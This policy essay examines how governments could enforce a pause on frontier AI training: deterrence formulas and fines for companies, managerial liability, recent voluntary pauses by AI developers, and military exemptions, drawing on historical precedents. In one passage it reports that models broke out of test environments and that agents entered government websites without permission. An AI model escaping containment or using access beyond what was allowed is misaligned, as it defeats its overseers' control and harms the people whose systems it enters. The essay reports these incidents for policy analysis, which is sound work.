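The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a problem for any plan that leaves inference unrestricted. Permitted machines could generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning while a much smaller hidden cluster trained on them. Hardwired chips would make this less effective because they could run only the approved model, not the improved one. The hidden model could still learn from the approved model's answers, but improving much beyond them would be harder.

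A new chip usually takes a year or more to design and manufacture, and old chips keep working for several years. The proposal would therefore come too late to help in a six-month pause. In a ten-year pause, it might matter more than any inspection, provided the government could keep track of the old chips until they were out of use.

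## Large companies: the gain from cheating and the penalty needed

Inspection deters a company only if getting caught would cost it more than cheating would earn. For the biggest developers, both amounts have become very large. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made its accounts public, so outsiders can now roughly estimate both amounts.

### What a pause would cost

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $67 billion a year, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That was 45 per cent more than the quarter before, but Mowshowitz considers the result disappointing and blames it largely on a period when rivals had better models. Customers can switch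 quickly. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and many large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

A pause that covered every domestic developer would hurt a company less than falling behind on its own, because its customers would have no better American model to switch to. But the company would still lose the growth that investors expect from its next model. Its lead would also shrink, since foreign developers and those working below the compute threshold could keep improving. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to have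 AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Anthropic would still have to pay for computing during a pause. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. A New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* comes to $807 billion at most, and some of those agreements are conditional. The firmest commitments are about $450 billion of cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. SpaceXAI will charge Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once the full capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, the contract would cost $18.6 billion over a six-month pause and $74 billion over two years.

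During a pause, companies could switch chips from training to serving customers, but how many would depend on demand. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training. Usage has grown a lot since then, so the share of compute that a pause would leave idle is probably smaller now, but it could still be large.

OpenAI looks more fragile than Anthropic. In a July presentation described in Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, it expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and to use $278 billion more cash than it generated. It expected revenue to grow from about $36 billion this year to $350 billion in 2030. A two-year pause from the start of 2027 would use half the time left for that growth. Partners finance much of the construction, and they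 would still owe their own lenders if OpenAI fell behind on its payments. Anthropic has little debt so far. Its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and Amodei hopes to borrow more cheaply later, but a long pause would make that difficult.

A paused company could also lose its staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and the listing made thousands of them millionaires, at least on paper. A long pause would cut the value of their shares and stop the work that many of them joined to do. If the specialists left, the company would be slow to restart after the pause.

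### The deterrence calculation

A company would gain much less from cheating than a pause costs it, because a hidden model cannot bring back all the lost business. Customers and inspectors would notice if its products suddenly improved. The gain comes mostly from using the model in-house and from having it ready on the day the pause ends. Call that gain G, the chance of being caught and punished p, and the penalty F. Cheating does not pay if

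p × F > G, or F > G / p

Suppose a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, a little less than Anthropic's at the third-quarter rate, secretly trains a model during a pause and gains a six-month lead. It would normally earn $30 billion in those six months. If the lead lets it earn a third more, it gains $10 billion, ignoring costs. If the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, the fine has to exceed $20 billion, a third of the company's annual revenue, for cheating to lose money on average. If the chance is 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $100 billion.

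The chance p has to cover every step from an inspector noticing the run to a court upholding the fine. Suppose inspectors find half of all hidden runs and 70 per cent of fines survive court challenges. Then p is 0.35, and the fine has to exceed about $29 billion.

The formula also assumes that a company keeps its gain after it is caught. If the government could take the gain away as well, the condition would be p × (F + G) > G, and the invented company would need a fine of only $10 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission did something like this on a small scale in 2021, when it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms built from users' pictures without proper consent. A frontier developer could delete its model too, but a hidden copy might survive, and its engineers would remember what they had learned.

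A $10 billion fine may be far too low for a company whose value depends on its future profits. If a secret lead raised the worth of a $1.5 trillion company by 5 per cent, its shareholders would gain $75 billion. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $150 billion to outweigh that gain. Legislators cannot know in advance how large a fine is needed. A fine set as a multiple of the estimated gain, or as a share of the company's market value, would therefore deter cheating more reliably than a fixed sum.

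The table applies existing and proposed penalties to the invented company, with the gain at $10 billion and the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Chance of being caught at which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: at most 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.8 billion | None: too small even if detection is certain |
| S. 2938: at least $1 million a day, for six months | About $180 million | None: too small even if detection is certain |
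| Fine of a third of annual revenue | $20 billion | 50% |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: dissolution | Up to $1.5 trillion | 0.7% |

The European cap and the American daily fine were not designed for a pause. A company gains much less from skipping the federal tests in S. 2938 than it would from a secret lead during a pause. At the minimum rate, the American fine would take 55 years to reach $20 billion. The European Commission can also take a model off the market, which is a stronger penalty because a large developer could lose more from missed European sales than from the maximum fine.

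### How often large companies cheat

Research on corporate fraud gives a rough idea of how often companies break rules when the stakes are high and how often anyone finds out. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) tried to measure undetected fraud. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and people examined their books much more closely than usual. If those clients had been about as honest as other companies, ordinary scrutiny would have missed any additional fraud that emerged among them.

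The comparison implied that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year. Their method probably understates the amount of fraud, because even the closer examination of Andersen's clients must have missed some. The 10 per cent is at the lower end of earlier estimates, which ran up to 18 per cent, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

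If each of six frontier developers independently had a 10 per cent chance of breaking a pause in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 47 per cent. If inspectors caught only a third of violations, the invented company's fine would have to exceed $30 billion, or half its revenue. Both figures are crude. A few people with a false spreadsheet can commit accounting fraud, while a large training run needs thousands of chips and many engineers, so inspectors inside the company ought to catch more than a third. But few accounting frauds would gain a company as much as a lead in AI.

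Volkswagen's diesel fraud is closer to what a pause enforcer would face, because the company deceived a technical test. From 2008 it sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test, such as a steering wheel that never turned, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road the software turned them down. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to test a few cars on ordinary roads, and found that one model emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. They published their results in May 2014.

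Volkswagen offered regulators technical excuses for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after they threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models. The official test had missed the cheating because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would look like, and the fraud emerged when outsiders measured the cars' emissions in normal use. An AI company could likewise keep its records and clusters in order for scheduled inspections, which is a good reason for inspectors to arrive unannounced. The confession also suggests that a regulator has more leverage when it controls something the company needs. During a pause, that might be permission to release an update or to restart training once the pause ends.

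The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, about 14 per cent of its 2015 revenue and almost certainly more than it earned from the deception. The company survived and sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016. The eventual penalty was large enough to satisfy the formula but did not deter the cheating, probably because the people involved did not expect to be caught or to pay the penalty themselves.

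### Fines that companies cannot pay

A company can lose no more than it owns. If its assets are worth A and its chance of being caught is p, its expected loss from a fine is at most p × A, however large the legal fine. A company with $15 billion in assets and a 50 per cent chance of being caught faces an expected loss of at most $7.5 billion, so no fine would deter it from cheating for a $10 billion gain.

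Anthropic is far from that point. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and then received about $79 billion from the listing. It could pay $20 billion out of savings. A $150 billion fine would take most of its money and leave it struggling to meet its cloud contracts. American courts can reduce a criminal fine that a company cannot afford, so prosecutors might never collect the full amount.

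A long pause would make this worse. The fixed bills would drain the companies' reserves, which would make a secret training run more tempting and leave them less money to lose to a fine. A company that expects to go bankrupt anyway risks almost nothing by cheating, and a new model might save it. OpenAI could reach that position sooner than Anthropic if investors stopped covering its losses. An enforcer might therefore be wise to help companies renegotiate their computing contracts, although helping some of the world's richest companies would be unpopular.

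### Making managers personally liable

Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, though they usually don't know what is running in the data centre. The managers who decide to cheat may own very little of the company. According to Alpha Architect's *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud*, such managers may break the law to enrich themselves even when the company loses more than it gains.

A $20 billion fine would take 1.3 per cent off the value of the $1.5 trillion company. A research director with $20 million of shares would lose about $270,000, and a bonus or promotion for delivering the best model could easily be worth more. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company between them, or roughly $21 billion each at the listing price, according to The Korea Times, but the same fine would cost each of them less than $300 million.

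Prison changes this calculation because a company can often cover its managers' fines, directly or through insurance, but it cannot serve their prison sentences. Someone with $20 million would probably turn down almost any bonus that came with a 10 per cent chance of five years in prison. The engineers needed for a secret training run would also risk prison, and each one who refuses to help makes the run harder to carry out.

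Prosecutors find it easier to convict the employees who carried out the cheating than the executives at the top. American courts sent one Volkswagen engineer to prison for 40 months and a manager for seven years. Germany did not convict four more former employees until 2025, and two of them received prison terms. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time of the scandal, denies wrongdoing, and a German court halted his trial in 2024 because of his health.

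A pause law could deal with this by requiring a named senior executive to sign a statement every quarter that the company had carried out no forbidden training, which would make it harder for the executive to plead ignorance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires something similar for company accounts and allows up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report. But a signature does not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Act, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

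### Penalties too harsh to use

Sanders and Casar would punish companies by dissolving them, and their summary lists no smaller penalty for companies. In theory this is an overwhelming deterrent, but it is difficult to get a government to carry it out.

Arthur Andersen is an example of dissolution. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Andersen gave up auditing public companies that summer, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work, though few of them had anything to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed. Prosecutors became more cautious with large companies. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money, and the Justice Department settled for $1.9 billion without a trial. The following year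 the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult.

A frontier AI company would be hard to close for similar reasons. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to The Indian Express, and many have built its models into their own work. Its cloud suppliers are counting on hundreds of billions of dollars from it. Someone would also have to take charge of the models, and selling them to a rival would give that rival the lead the pause forbids. According to LegisLetter, S. 2938 requires the Energy Department to develop options, including nationalisation, for extreme cases. Nationalisation would keep services running, but the government would then own the model it had prohibited.

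The threat of dissolution can work without being very credible. If the invented company had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the threat would deter it as long as its directors saw at least a 1.3 per cent chance that the government would carry it out. But if they were sure the government was bluffing, the company would face no other penalty under the summary. With an all-or-nothing penalty, a company that miscalculated and exceeded the threshold by 5 per cent would also have a strong reason to hide the mistake, and one that had already broken the law would have no reason to stop.

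A graduated scale would avoid much of this. The regulator could be lenient with companies that reported their own mistakes, fine deliberate violators a multiple of their gain, and reserve dissolution for repeated offences. It could also bar a violator from training for a period after the pause ended for everyone else. If the chance of being caught were 50%, deterring a company from seeking a six-month lead would take an exclusion of more than twelve months. The regulator wouldn't have to put a dollar value on the lead, and a company with no cash could still serve the penalty. The exclusion would be a weak deterrent in an open-ended pause, though, because the company might not expect training ever to resume.

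### When companies stopped voluntarily

AI companies have already halted some training without any law, and their record is mixed evidence of how they would respond to one. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with one that dropped the commitment. It argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

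Both leading companies nevertheless stopped some work that summer, after their models broke out of test environments. For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned run was still on hold, that smaller runs continued, and that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays". Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

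OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again on 20 September, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's pause and ten days after Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and later said that the pause had put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

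On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could check the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus had also listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. The essay still accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This slightly strengthens the case for signed statements with penalties attached, since even a sceptic gave more weight to a claim the company could be sued over.

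The voluntary pauses show that a frontier developer can stop its largest runs at short notice, keep serving customers and start again, so a company facing a legal order could hardly argue that compliance was technically impossible. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would obey for two years. Each pause lasted weeks or a few months, and the company itself decided what to stop and when to resume. The summer and September pauses also followed break-ins by the companies' own models, which gave them commercial and legal reasons to stop. A binding order would matter most when a company believed its safeguards were ready and the government disagreed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to "either business or political pressure",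 which leaves that judgement with Anthropic.

A law would remove one of the reasons Anthropic gave in February, because its American rivals would have to stop too. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that most of the slowdown has to be industry-wide. Companies that want to slow down but fear being overtaken should find a binding rule easier to obey than a promise. They would still worry about foreign developers and about whether the government was catching domestic cheats.

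Anthropic's response to California's AI safety law may be a better guide to ordinary compliance. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic wrote one in addition to its own policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company will, if necessary, prepare one document for the law and another "for real". This is legal and common in other industries. But a developer that treated a pause the same way would comply only with its wording, and could legally continue any work the order failed to prohibit, however large the penalty for violations.

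## Militaries and intelligence agencies

A company that wants to break a pause has to hide from the government, while a defence ministry or intelligence agency can ask the government for an exemption. The ministry or agency will have powerful arguments, since a pause would stop it from building something that a rival may be building in secret.

### Why governments exempt themselves

Fear of rivals is the main motive. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that governments now link AI with survival and military advantage, and that each would have to hold back without knowing whether the others were doing the same. He thinks this defeats even a limited, conditional pause, because inspectors cannot examine a model the way they examine a reactor. He is right about finished models, but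 a large training run needs a building full of chips, so inspections could ease some of the fear if the inspectors could get in.

Outside inspectors often can't check what computers at military sites are being used for. El Capitan, the supercomputer that simulates American nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 44,000 AMD processors, each about as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in AI. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could carry out 10^25 operations in about a week. The machine's existence is public, but the laboratory has good reason to keep outsiders away from its calculations.

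The enforcer would also answer to the same president as the armed forces. Sanders and Casar propose a cabinet-level department, whose head the president could dismiss. The penalties they propose would have little effect on other parts of the government. A fine on the Pentagon would move public money from one account to another, and nobody would dissolve the National Security Agency (NSA). A president could pardon any official who faced prison.

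Contractors are easier to punish than the agencies that hire them. In June 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. The Department of Energy owned the plant, but prosecutors charged Rockwell, the company that ran it. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, and no department official faced charges. Later that year Congress let states fine federal sites for mishandling hazardous waste. A pause law could similarly let someone outside the executive branch take a federal agency to court, though the government could ask the judge to exclude evidence as a state secret.

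### Arguments for and against an exemption

The case for an exemption starts with the risk that a foreign state agrees to a pause and then cheats. If it secretly trained a much stronger model, it could use that model to break into military networks, power grids and banks. A government that had stopped all its own training might not understand the attack, let alone stop it. To guard against this, a government would want a small team to keep training models in a secure place and find weaknesses in the country's software before an enemy did.

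American agencies value such models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos model for defensive security work. The NSA reportedly began using it, even though the Pentagon had declared the company a national security risk the month before.

But defenders could keep running Mythos during a pause on training, and attackers who had only models from before the pause would gain no new advantage. The case for further training therefore depends on how likely a foreign government is to cheat, how much it would gain by cheating, and whether spies would notice in time.

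Defensive work can also go wrong, because agencies that look for software flaws use some of them for spying. The NSA used a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, according to the Washington Post, before somebody stole the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Somebody could steal and publish a secretly trained model in the same way.

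Exempting militaries and intelligence agencies makes least sense if the main danger is losing control of the model. They have no special method for controlling a superintelligence, and their laboratories would have fewer outside checks than a company's. Most independent evaluators lack security clearance, researchers could not publish what went wrong, and an employee who told a newspaper might go to prison. The work would probably also focus on cyberattacks and weapons, which are among the abilities that supporters of a pause fear most.

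Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, so a military exemption would benefit those companies too. By mid-July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. If a defence contract released a developer from the pause, most of the companies the pause was meant to stop could continue their work. They could assign their best teams and largest clusters to government projects, then use what they learned in commercial products. A company that could earn $10 billion from a six-month lead would take a $200 million contract even at a loss.

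Foreign governments could not tell a defensive programme from an offensive one, because a model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. They would probably demand the same exemption for their own programmes, and the pause would then bind only organisations without military connections.

### Exemptions in current laws and bills

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act leaves national security to the member states. It also excludes AI systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors, and has no compute limit, reporting duty or end date. Its drafters had limited choice, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

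The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. According to a recital, the Act applies to a military system once somebody uses it for civilian purposes or policing, even temporarily. It also applies to systems intended for both military and civilian use, so a company that sells the same system to banks and a defence ministry still has to comply. But a developer could train a model solely for the ministry and prepare a civilian version later, in which case the Act would not apply until the training was over. A pause law that copied this exclusion would need to forbid any civilian use of an exempt model or any model derived from it.

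The 2026 American bills differ on military AI. Neither the published summaries of the Sanders bill nor the U.S. Senate text on data centres contains a military exemption, but bills specifically about military AI would let the Pentagon keep developing it. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary of a bill by the Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin, urges the armed forces to adopt tested AI "at speed and at scale". According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, the bill would ban AI control of nuclear launches and restrict the use of AI for domestic surveillance. It would also prohibit autonomous lethal force unless humans strictly supervised it and the defence secretary personally signed a waiver. The Pentagon would have to issue unclassified notices within five days, but it could put important details in a classified annex.

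A bill by Senator Adam Schiff of California would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons, require records of how the military chose its targets, and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Both bills mainly govern how the military uses AI, so they would do little to stop it from training a more powerful model. The personal waiver in Slotkin's bill could still be useful in a pause, because a named official would have to take responsibility for every exception.

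### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a defence ministry can react when a supplier sets limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

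In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing, for which it argued Claude was not reliable enough, and on surveillance, where it argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause.

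On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

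The courts have reached different conclusions, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even without a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

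The Washington case is still open. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

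The dispute shows how far the Pentagon will go to stop a supplier from limiting its choices, although it was about access to a finished model and doesn't show that the Pentagon would defy a ban on training. If a pause regulator ordered a contractor to stop a training run and the Pentagon told it to continue, many companies would remember what happened to Anthropic and obey the Pentagon. They could not count on quick help from a judge. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. A pause law should therefore state that it overrides any military contract or supply order, and protect companies that refuse to break it.

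*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that developers could instruct their models not to help with AI research. But under the September ruling, if a supplier trained a model to refuse such work, the Pentagon could argue that this was manipulation and exclude the supplier. The law would need to protect these refusals too.

Inspectors could learn little about military use from the suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic also cannot update a delivered Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. A strict pause would therefore leave the armed forces with the faults in their existing models, which would give them reasonable grounds to ask for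 an exemption.

### How secret work survived earlier bans

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and told the Pentagon to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The CIA had a small collection at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland. CIA staff took back about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and put it in an agency storeroom, where the agency found it in 1975.

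A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church held public hearings on the toxin that September. Richard Helms, who had run the CIA in 1970, testified that he had told his staff to get rid of it, but nobody could produce a written order. Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist who had kept the toxin, said he had understood Nixon's order to apply to the Defense Department. Nobody was known to have used the toxin after the ban, so keeping it did little harm. A forbidden AI model would be just as easy to store and far easier to copy. The case also shows that a ban can fail even when senior officials don't plan to evade it, if a few middle-ranking officials decide it doesn't apply to them and nobody inspects what they have stored.

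In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Total Information Awareness, a programme to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. After a public outcry, Congress cut off its funding in September 2003, in section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for 2004. But the same section allowed work to continue on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, which lawmakers described in a classified annex. Agencies could use the tools only abroad or against non-US citizens.

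In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two central parts of the programme had moved to a research unit at the NSA's headquarters under the names Basketball and Topsail. A contractor from the original programme continued the work. At a public Senate hearing that February, Ron Wyden of Oregon asked whether intelligence agencies had taken over some of the projects. General Michael Hayden, then the deputy director of national intelligence, offered to answer in closed session. Congress had closed the DARPA office and restricted the tools' use against Americans, but the research went on, and the public could not check whether agencies respected the limits. A pause that banned a particular project, rather than all training above a threshold, would encourage agencies to continue the work under another name.

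The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme was a much larger deception. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, with no exemption for militaries, but it did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. From 1974 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

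In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. American and British teams visited several Biopreparat sites, but Russia never let them into its military biological laboratories. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas later reconstructed much of the programme's history from interviews and from a Soviet official's papers at the Hoover Institution.

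Large secret projects can therefore last longer than a simple estimate of whistleblowing would predict. Biopreparat stayed mostly hidden for 15 years because its staff had nowhere safe to report it and many knew only their own part. Classified work in a democracy has some of the same features, but employees who speak out face far milder punishment and can at least go to an inspector general or a legislator.

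The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the closest of these precedents to an AI pause, because it was temporary and rivals observed it together. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October 1958, when they began treaty talks with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. They did so without a treaty requiring the moratorium or inspectors to check it.

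American weapons scientists continued nuclear experiments on a tiny scale. From January 1960 to August 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out 35 experiments to find out whether an accident could set off a bomb. None released nuclear energy equivalent to more than about 180 grams of TNT. President Eisenhower had accepted that these were not weapons tests, and Los Alamos did not publish an account of them until 1987.

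Soviet scientists used the moratorium on nuclear testing to prepare for new tests. On 30 August 1961 their government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at roughly 50 megatons. The tests did not break a treaty, and Eisenhower had said in December 1959 that the United States also considered itself free to resume. But the Americans were less ready. They tested underground within two weeks but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962 President Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

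The moratorium did stop full-scale tests by all three countries for nearly three years. In 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could largely detect from outside the other's territory. For an AI pause, the preparation is more worrying, because a military laboratory could collect data, write training code and buy chips without starting a forbidden run, then begin at full speed on the day the pause ended or collapsed.

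### Stockpiles and closed sites

In August 2026 Barnett warned that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some computing capacity outside the monitoring system. They might also refuse to let anyone track the chips already in sensitive military data centres. A stockpile would be affordable, since 100,000 H100s at about $25,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, roughly a quarter of one per cent of annual American defence spending.

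A chip registry would have to include government buyers and cover purchases made before the pause. Otherwise a defence ministry could legally order chips while the legislature was still debating the pause.

Barnett points out that closed sites cause trouble even if a government is honest, because its rivals still need evidence that it has no secret programme. He cites the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep distrust. New START later allowed the host to cover its warheads during inspections, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspectors might similarly count the chips in a military data centre and measure the traffic between them without reading the data. But a chip count alone proves much less than a warhead count, because a warhead has one purpose, while the same chip can run a weather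 forecast and then train a forbidden model.

Barnett suggests that satellite pictures, studies of power supplies and supply-chain records could partly replace inspections if a government refuses all entry. These methods would work least well on a base that already uses a lot of electricity. He also notes that few researchers can advance AI significantly, so their disappearance into a secret programme might attract attention. Watching for disappearances would work less well if the programme hired a company whose researchers stayed at their usual desks.

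### Choosing a rule for the armed forces

The simplest rule exempts neither militaries nor intelligence agencies. Any employee who saw a forbidden training run would know it was illegal, and a contractor's staff could not claim that a military customer had authorised it. The case of the CIA's toxins suggests that the law should name the armed forces, intelligence agencies, national laboratories and their contractors, and that each agency head should sign an inventory of chips and training runs that somebody else then checks. Biopreparat shows that even a clear prohibition achieves little if inspectors cannot enter the buildings. Without an exemption, however, a government that came to believe a rival was cheating could not lawfully respond with training of its own, so it might end the pause altogether.

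A narrow exemption could set a compute quota for work such as adapting existing models to cyber defence. A quota of 10^24 FLOP a year, for example, would be a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and about 80 H100s running all year would use it up. The Los Alamos experiments are encouraging because the scientists did useful safety work with explosions far too small for a weapon.

But algorithmic progress would make a fixed compute quota more generous every year, whereas 180 grams of TNT always releases the same energy. The quota would therefore have to shrink along with the main threshold, and the law would have to stop agencies from using several years' quotas on one model. The size of the quota should be public even if the work is secret. If Soviet intelligence had noticed the Los Alamos experiments, it would have had no good way to know how small they were.

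A government could also put all exempt work into one programme under civilian supervision. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies, at facilities with strict security. He expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than competing company or national projects. Because the project would build frontier AI, it would need a strict compute limit to fit within a pause. A single programme would give inspectors fewer places to watch and make it harder for each contractor to claim its own exemption.

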